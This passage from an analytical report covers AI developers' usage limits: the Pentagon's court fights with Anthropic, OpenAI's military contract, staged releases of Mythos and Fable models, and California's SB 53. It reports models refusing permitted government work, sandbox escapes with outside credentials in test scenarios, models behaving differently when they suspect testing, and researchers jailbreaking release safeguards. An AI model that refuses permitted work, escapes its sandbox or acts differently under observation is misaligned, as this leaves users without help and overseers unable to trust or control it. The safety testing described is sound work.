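| Cloud-only deployment | Still binds | Keeps OpenAI's models off the drone until both sides agree otherwise |
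| Classifiers | Still work while OpenAI controls them | Cannot screen another company's model on the drone |
| Cleared staff | Can object, but have no published veto | Have no role in another company's model |

OpenAI overstates its case when it argues that cloud-only deployment rules out fully autonomous weapons because such weapons would need a model on the device. A drone with a data link could take instructions from a model on a distant server, although an enemy could jam the link. As small models improve, the military will have more reason to put one on the drone. The contract prevents the military from using OpenAI's models for this, but not from buying a suitable model elsewhere.

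The classifiers may also conflict with the first clause, which lets the department use the system for all lawful purposes. OpenAI retains "full discretion" over its safeguards, but the published clauses do not specify which provision prevails if a classifier blocks a lawful use. Classifiers also cannot always detect the purpose of a request. A request to find patterns in a list of phone numbers looks much the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters.

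OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim has some merit on technical control, since Anthropic could neither monitor nor block the military's use of Claude Gov. But Anthropic's wording was firmer, because its two exclusions did not depend on the department's own policies. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone and said it did not reflect his considered views.

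OpenAI can cancel the contract if the department breaks the terms, but it must first discover the breach. The public cannot see how the department uses the system, so it cannot tell whether OpenAI's limits have held. The company repeated its three red lines in July and supports legislation on the riskiest military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

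### Google, xAI and the other suppliers

By May, Google, xAI and other developers had also reached agreements for classified work. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan to put xAI's Grok on the classified and unclassified networks. Hegseth had announced the plan at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

Hegseth's memo applies to every contract for AI services, so these companies had to accept "any lawful use" if officials followed his order. Google had removed its published bans on weapons and surveillance in 2025, so neither would conflict with that requirement. OpenAI had asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, so other suppliers may have similar safeguards. But a company that never asked for those safeguards may have agreed to lawful use with no further limits.

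Anthropic and OpenAI both had models good enough for classified work in the same week, so capability alone cannot explain why Anthropic refused and OpenAI signed. Capability did affect each side's bargaining power. The department valued Claude highly, which gave Anthropic some leverage, but the department could threaten to drop Claude only because other companies' models could replace it. As more developers catch up, customers can more easily leave a supplier whose limits they dislike.

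### The California court finds retaliation

On August 27, Lin ruled in the case before her, which concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252. That law lets the secretary exclude suppliers from sensitive military computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin concluded that Congress had meant covert acts such as hacking. Anthropic had openly told the department what it would not agree to and had offered to help it switch to another supplier.

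The government's explanation also changed during the case. Michael declared on March 17 that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not access a model once the department had installed it, and that each new version went through outside testing first. A week later, Michael wrote only about the danger of future updates. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*, government lawyer Eric Hamilton described the fear that Anthropic "will manipulate the software" if it disapproves of what the military is doing.

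Lin found several procedural failures too. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and she saw no sign that he had. The department's regulations required a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished it one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

Beyond the statutory question, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. The two usage limits had been in place for years, during which the department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and never raised a supply chain concern. Officials first threatened the designation after the dispute reached the press, and they acted the day after Amodei's public refusal. In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic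 a chance to respond before acting.

Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and confirmed that the department could stop buying Claude whenever it liked. She objected to punishing Anthropic beyond ending the department's business with it.

### The D.C. Circuit requires no malice

The other case concerned 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic filed it directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. On September 25 the court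 upheld the designation by two votes to one.

| | California court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest conduct covered | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Is malice required? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
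| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. By that definition, Anthropic manipulates Claude whenever it trains the model not to do something, whatever its motive. The judges accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive under the other law, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The two rulings on the statutes are therefore compatible.

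The appeals court counted Claude's refusals against Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the opinion's reasoning that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the department could reasonably fear that a critical defence system running on Claude would "fail to engage".

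The evidence for this fear was modest. Lin had examined one episode in 2025, when Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had questioned a use of Claude, but the company did nothing to stop it, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection.

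The majority's argument was stronger on the consequences of a failure. If Claude refuses a question, a public health researcher can rephrase it, but a missile defence crew may not have time. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the court asked only whether the secretary's judgment was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

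The ruling creates a problem for any developer that wants its limits to bind the military. A developer that writes a limit only into the contract has to trust the customer to comply, but if it trains the limit into the model, the government can cite the training as a security risk. OpenAI may be more exposed to that charge than Anthropic, because it runs the classifiers itself and can change them while the department is using the system. Hegseth agreed to those safeguards, but the D.C. Circuit's reading gives a future secretary grounds to object to them.

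The courts disagreed more directly about why the government acted. The majority saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public advocacy and its exclusion. As National Law Review describes the opinion, the department had not retaliated during years of advocacy and had kept negotiating after Amodei published his views. Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority's view, because he demanded a contract term and did not ask Anthropic to stay silent. But his attempt to ban unrelated business with Anthropic fits Lin's account better, because it had little to do with securing military systems. Perhaps the government excluded Anthropic for refusing the term, and punished it more harshly because of the publicity.

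Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "otherwise manipulate", which comes at the end of a list of hostile acts, should cover only acts of the same kind. Under a broader reading, she warned, a contractor that enforces a limit the government dislikes must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, asks whether a cloud company also becomes a risk if it warns that it will cut off customers who do not pay.

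Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers nearly every contractor. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request appears to be pending. Such petitions seldom succeed, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling.

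### Should a supplier have a say?

The government's main argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but cannot remove Amodei. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a conservative think tank, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The D.C. Circuit's majority likewise held that balancing the risks of AI in defence is a job for the president and the secretary.

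Anthropic agreed that the department makes military decisions, but argued that a supplier may decide what it sells and that the department could buy from someone else. A refusal is not much of a veto if the customer can easily find a replacement. Thayer's argument is strongest when the customer already depends on the product, and the department did depend on Claude to some extent. In March, the department gave itself 180 days, until around September 1, to remove Anthropic's products. On September 11, it still expected to need until October to move all its classified AI work, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

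Anthropic reduced this problem by offering to keep supplying its models during the transition, at nominal cost and with support from its engineers. The department also knew about both limits from the beginning. Its complaint would have been much stronger if Anthropic had introduced them after the military came to rely on Claude.

Michael gave a more troubling account, claiming that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Lin treated this as an offer to be flexible, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations. But a commander who has to call a company during an attack would understandably see the company as having a veto. A ban with no exceptions might be easier to plan around than one whose exceptions depend on a phone call.

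The democratic argument also supports a role for Congress. The department can change its own policies without a vote, and a lawful-use contract then permits whatever the new policies and existing statutes allow. A statute on buying Americans' data, for example, would settle the surveillance dispute more democratically than a company's terms or a secretary's memo.

### What the refusal cost

Anthropic's agreement with the department was worth up to $200 million over two years. The company estimated that full enforcement of the government's measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" and eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients.

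In the rule given earlier, B is the yearly gain from dropping a limit. When only the contract was at stake, B was at most about $100 million. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, Hegseth's threat raised B at least twentyfold in a few days, though the models hadn't changed. Anthropic still kept its limits. It may have valued its reputation and staff at more than B, acted from conviction, or expected the courts to block the harshest measures.

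On March 26, Lin suspended the measures before her, which let civilian agencies keep using Claude. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the designation, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The D.C. Circuit's ruling gives defence contractors another reason to avoid Claude. National Law Review predicts that some will remove it entirely, because they cannot easily tell whether an accounting or personnel tool counts as part of their work for the government.

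The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had nevertheless risen since the exclusion, reportedly to more than $900 billion. Lin had answered a similar argument from the government by saying that her injunction had prevented much of the damage. Steptoe reported that, as of October 19, the department had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Investors may have admired Anthropic's refusal, but the company also released stronger models over the same period, so its higher valuation doesn't show that refusing helped it.

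## 2026: The strongest models go to vetted users first, then to the public

On April 7, 2026, while suing the government over its Pentagon blacklisting, Anthropic announced that only selected organisations could use its best model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find and attack weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic had removed mention of cyberattacks from its frontier safety framework six weeks earlier, so the restriction came from the announcement rather than from a threshold in that document.

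### What Mythos Preview could do

In a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Automated tools had run a faulty line in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine. It found nearly all of these flaws without human guidance.

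Developers had already fixed these flaws, so outsiders could check them. For many other flaws, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, which lets it prove later what it had found without helping attackers in the meantime.

The same skill helps people who repair software, so Anthropic gave them the model first, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme had eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use.

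Anthropic expected the partners' head start to be short, predicting on June 2 that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The same day, it expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, many of which ran or supplied critical infrastructure. By then the existing partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

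### What Anthropic promised

In April, Anthropic wrote that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", but that its eventual goal was to let users "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". It would first need to make progress on safeguards that detect and block the most dangerous outputs, which it planned to try out on a less dangerous Opus model.

In the April text, Anthropic said it had no plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone, but intended to release models like it once safeguards were good enough. Anthropic did not specify how good the safeguards had to be or who would judge them.

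Many readers took away a simpler message. In June CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had said it "will not release Mythos-class models to the general public" because adequate safeguards did not exist. Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had initially considered such models too dangerous to release.

### Fable 5: one model, two levels of access

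Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on June 9, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Safety classifiers check whether each request to Fable 5 concerns hacking, biology, chemistry, or distillation. If it does, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Mythos 5 launched without the hacking safeguards. Anthropic began keeping customers' data from both models for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests.

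According to Anthropic, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no rerouting. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to withhold a few dangerous abilities, but this also kept the public from using it for ordinary programming and office work. With two levels of access, the company could sell the ordinary work to everyone and still restrict the rest. In the rule given earlier, that reduces B, the yearly gain from dropping a limit, because the company can earn most of the money while keeping the limit.

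### Were the safeguards good enough?

Anthropic judged the safeguards "robust enough for a general release" and published several kinds of evidence.

| Test | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks, with no attempt to evade the safeguards | Fable made no progress | Real attackers would try to evade them |
| Single harmful requests from an outside partner, some using 30 public jailbreak techniques | Fable complied with none | Real attackers can keep trying over a long conversation |
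| An automated attacker with 400 turns per task | Fable resisted better than earlier public models | Most of the tasks were simple |
| A bug bounty lasting over 1,000 hours | Nobody found a universal jailbreak | Attackers could soon spend more time than this |
| A brief test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body | AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak | A longer test might have succeeded |

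A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. AISI's result is the most worrying in the table because its testers had only a short time and did not get stuck. Anthropic said openly that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and difficult enough to develop that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. This aim is sensible, but the tests measure how hard the safeguards are to break more than how quickly Anthropic would notice a break.

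The timing is awkward too. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop" the safeguards needed for a general release, but a week later it had them. Outside testers had been attacking Fable's safeguards for weeks by then, so perhaps Anthropic was waiting for results, or perhaps the June 2 statement was already out of date when Anthropic published it. Neither document explains what changed that week.

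Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hurry. Nolan notes that the company had confidentially filed to go public just over a week before the launch. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that Chris Boehm of the security firm Zero Networks thought the release was partly competitive, since being first to sell such a model matters. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product head, told Nolan that the company released the model when it did mainly because it felt more confident in its safeguards.

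For safety, Anthropic sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the weaker model, although it knew that many of them were harmless and that customers would complain. A company that cared only about revenue would probably have made the classifiers less strict.

### The government cuts off access

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government used an export control directive to order Anthropic to withhold Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls against frontier AI.

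The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and found that all of them could write the same demonstration. If so, the researchers had found a gap in the safeguards but had not reached any of the abilities that made Mythos dangerous.

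Anthropic complied but objected strongly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The company supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases. The government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. The new classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding.

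Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testers, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, the recall is hard to justify on technical grounds. But Anthropic had a strong incentive to play the problem down.

The directive seems to have had a motive other than the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The government withdrew the directive after 18 days and a technical fix, but was still defending the Pentagon's designation in court that autumn.

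Part of the problem was that nobody had agreed on how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a recall. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure. A scale like this could also have set a threshold for meeting the April promise.

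### Who can use what by November

Anthropic widened access in several steps. In August it cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85%, but still barred work that could help either a researcher or an attacker, such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Later that month it let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model instructions, which Anthropic says makes it harder to use for an attack (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

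In October Anthropic reorganised its vetting scheme for security work into three tiers, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. It released the current models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9, and they again share one underlying model.

| Route | Who can use it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Any paying customer | General work; Opus models answer many requests about hacking and biology |
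| Claude Security | Customers on Enterprise plans | Scans by Mythos 5.2, without direct access to the model |
| Defense Access | Vetted organisations and individuals | Defensive work, such as analysing malware and responding to attacks |
| Red Team Access | Vetted organisations, up to 75 users each | Authorised attacks that test a system's defences |
| Specialized Access | Organisations vetted with the US government, up to 25 users each | Authorised high-risk tests of systems such as power grids |
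| Life Sciences Verification Program | Vetted life scientists | Biology research that Fable restricts |

Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the model is available to vetted "organizations", but individuals can also get it through the Defense Access tier. An independent researcher can apply with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. In April, Anthropic had itself chosen about 50 organisations for access.

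The classifiers have also become less restrictive. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic says the safeguards are just as robust. That may be true, but outsiders can't tell from the number of blocked requests. If the old classifier blocked 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, the new one would block about 450, which could include all 20 or none of them. Outsiders would need to know how many dangerous requests now get through.

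By November, the classifiers mattered more than whether a model carried the Mythos name. On a test of rediscovering 1,829 known software flaws, Opus 5.5 without safeguards found 81.3%, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. Within months, then, ordinary customers were using a model whose underlying hacking ability matched that of a restricted one, and classifiers kept most of them from using that ability.

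### Did Anthropic keep its promise?

Anthropic never opened Mythos Preview to the public, so it kept the literal promise it had made about that model. Keeping it became easy once Mythos 5 replaced Mythos Preview at less than half the price.

For Mythos-class models in general, "widened on its stated condition" fits best. Anthropic said in April that it wanted to release such models once it had better safeguards, and it later released one with them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* noted how quickly the company went from restricting the model to selling a public version, but also that wider access had always depended on safeguards.

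The April announcement doesn't support the charge that Anthropic broke a promise of a lasting ban. Even CyberScoop's version gave the lack of safeguards as the reason for the restriction. A better criticism is that the condition for release was so loose that Anthropic could decide when it had met it. In April the company spoke of making "progress" on safeguards, and in June it recalled having required safeguards strong enough to "reliably prevent misuse". Given AISI's partial success, Anthropic arguably met the first condition, but it is doubtful that it met the second.

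A firmer promise might have been to launch only after AISI had spent, say, 500 hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Outsiders could then have checked whether Anthropic had met the condition for launching on June 9. The company might have had to wait a few more weeks.

Growing capability gave Anthropic a reason to restrict the model, but also gave it more to lose by doing so, because the same model was the best available for ordinary work. Anthropic resolved this conflict by building filters. OpenAI could not do the same with GPT-2 in 2019 because it was publishing the model for people to run themselves.

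### OpenAI vets more people

OpenAI had started vetting users for security work two months before Glasswing. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on February 5. Individuals could verify their identity automatically, and a limited set of organisations could get models that refused fewer requests.

On April 14, a week after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI expanded the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's main model with fewer restrictions, though OpenAI gave it first to a limited group of vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted the expansion with the roughly 40 organisations that were getting Mythos Preview.

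The two companies used different criteria to decide whom to trust. Anthropic began with organisations whose failure would do the most damage. It estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI wrote in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It preferred objective checks, such as proof of identity, that a small hospital could pass as easily as a bank.

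OpenAI's approach helps many more defenders than Anthropic's, but criminals may also pass its identity check. The check mainly makes users traceable, so it depends on the company noticing misuse afterwards. Anthropic's approach admits fewer bad actors but leaves most defenders with weaker tools, while attackers may soon get strong ones elsewhere.

By May, OpenAI had three levels of access. The standard GPT-5.5 would refuse to write an exploit for a published flaw. The version for vetted defenders would write one to test a fix, and GPT-5.5-Cyber could also run authorised tests against a live system. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says OpenAI intended the Cyber version to be more willing than GPT-5.5 to do such work, but not much more capable. Like Anthropic, OpenAI was restricting what a model would agree to do more than it was restricting access to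 the model itself.

OpenAI said that approval for the programme did not automatically include GPT-5.5-Cyber, and that approved organisations could not pass their access on to customers. The company offered tiers of access to a later model, GPT-5.6, under the name Daybreak. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports a test using cyber requests that OpenAI restricts. The standard model answered 1.5% of them, the version in the Daybreak Blue tier about 2%, and the older GPT-5.5-Cyber 57.3%. Vetting can therefore make very little difference for a user in a lower tier.

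OpenAI tightened its account checks as it gave more people access. From September 1 it required every Daybreak user to have a hardware security key, a physical device that makes an account much harder to steal. In May it had said that access would broaden as its identity checks, rules on approved uses and monitoring improved. This case also counts as "widened on its stated condition", with the same reservation that OpenAI decides when these safeguards have improved enough.

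In April, Anthropic's programme covered about 50 organisations, while OpenAI's covered thousands of people. Mythos Preview may well have been the stronger model, which would justify more caution, but probably not such a large difference in access. By October, Anthropic's programme looked much more like OpenAI's, with tiers, identity checks and places for individuals.

### People outside the list get in

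An access limit can also fail without the developer changing its mind. In April, Bloomberg News reported that a few people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. They had not used it for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside supplier's systems.

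If the report is right, the limit failed on its first day, when the list of approved users was shortest. The harm seems to have been small, mainly because these users apparently did not want to attack anyone. The case also gives reason to doubt that a developer always knows who is using a restricted model.

The risk of an outsider gaining access grows with the number of approved organisations. If each organisation independently has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200, which is roughly how many Glasswing had by June. Anthropic and OpenAI now require stronger account security from many of their vetted users, which should lower the risk for each one, but they are also admitting far more users.

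### Microsoft promises to keep people in control

Microsoft has promised to limit its models' autonomy rather than access to them. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that the company would build very capable systems that stay within limits and under human control. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to let people shut them down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

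Microsoft had not yet used the draft code in training and planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. It is too early to put the code in any of the six outcome categories. Microsoft could still weaken it before it takes effect, as xAI did when it removed the thresholds from its draft framework.

If both rules survive, Microsoft's models will have to obey them for the company to keep its promise. Microsoft could show that they do with tests in which a model can succeed only by breaking a rule. Anthropic already runs such a test, with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment the model is supposed to stay inside. Most of the tasks are impossible without escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security.

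Under Microsoft's draft, a model given an impossible task should fail. A rate of 3.1% would still mean about 56 violations in 1,800 scenarios, so Microsoft would have to explain whether "must" means never or almost never. Test results may also overstate how well a model behaves if it behaves better in situations that look like tests. Mythos 5.2 more often produced text about possibly being tested than earlier Claude models did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Good evidence would therefore include records from ordinary use, ideally checked by someone outside Microsoft.

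The code covers only the models that Microsoft builds, but the company also sells other developers' models, including Fable 5.2, through its Foundry service. A customer who finds that a Microsoft model stops too often could switch to one of those without leaving Microsoft, and Microsoft would still be complying with its code. If many customers switched, Microsoft would have a commercial reason to relax the rule for its own models. Outsiders could notice the change only if Microsoft had already been publishing the test results.

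## 2025–2026: Laws, contracts, technical controls and inspectors that make a limit bind

Developers can change most of the limits described so far whenever they like, as Microsoft can with its code of conduct. Laws, contracts, technical controls and outside inspectors can take away some of that freedom. They differ in what they hold fixed, who can change them, who can detect a breach and what the consequences are.

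### California makes developers follow their own frameworks

California enacted Senate Bill 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the following January. The law prohibits a large developer from breaking its own frontier safety framework. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a large developer as one that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

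The company must publish its framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing and the security of model weights. But the law sets no thresholds and doesn't specify which safeguards a dangerous model needs, so a company could probably set its thresholds very high and still comply.

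When a company releases a new frontier model, it must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. Signatories of the White House commitments had promised something similar, but the state can enforce this requirement.

A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define the term. The deadline seems to run from the date of the change, so a company could rewrite a rule, release a model under it the next day and publish the new rule and the justification weeks later. Anthropic's 2023 policy was stricter because it required the company to publish a change before acting on it.

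California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. The fine is small for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, or $1 million every 26 minutes, though a careless release might involve several violations and a lawsuit would bring bad publicity.

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company has followed its framework, so the law relies heavily on staff to report violations. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a violation they have good reason to suspect. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter. The amendments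 removed these protections for contractors, some of whom might test models for dangerous abilities.

The law covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve a model providing expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A company could therefore drop a ban on surveillance or police face recognition without having to justify the change under this law. The law also excludes risks from lawful federal activity and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so it would do little to help a developer resist the Pentagon's lawful-use terms.

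### A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under the law came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place.

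OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber skills with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. But the company admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It had explained its interpretation in the safety report released with the model.

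Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored the law, did not find the wording ambiguous. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, adds that the safety report's introduction described OpenAI as "activating associated safeguards", but that OpenAI conceded on a later page that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Gallagher was writing for the Midas Project, which made the accusation, but anyone can check the quotation.

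Even if OpenAI sincerely believed its interpretation, that might not be a complete defence. The law excuses a false statement about compliance if the company made it reasonably and in good faith, but has no such exception for failing to comply. A court would first have to decide what the framework required. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public penalty appears to have followed. "Reinterpreted" is the closest of the six outcomes, because OpenAI released a model that a reader of the framework could reasonably have expected it to hold back.

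Gallagher describes two similar disputes. In one, xAI promised in August 2025 not to deploy any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. California's law was not yet in force.

Google's dispute came after the law took effect. In its framework, Google promises to run new risk tests after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini's Deep Think mode, which then scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google first said its tests of the older model still applied, and later said it had run additional ones. If it did run them, it may have kept its promise, but the public couldn't see the results.

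### Rewriting the rule, or keeping a thinner one

A law that requires a company to follow its own framework doesn't prevent the company from rewriting it. Suppose a framework requires 30 days of outside testing before each release. A company that releases a model after 20 days of testing has broken the law. But if it first shortens the requirement to 10 days and publishes the change with a reason, even a poor one, it has complied.

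A company can also write a separate, less demanding document to comply with the law. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund confirm that the new document is meant to satisfy the company's legal obligations. According to Gallagher, it defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's most detailed promises therefore remained in a voluntary document, and in February 2026 the company removed the promise to pause from it.

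The law still has some bearing on that voluntary document. It bars developers from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk, so Anthropic would take a legal risk if it claimed to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy while ignoring it. A prosecutor might also argue that the policy is itself a "frontier AI framework", which the law defines broadly as documented protocols for managing such risks.

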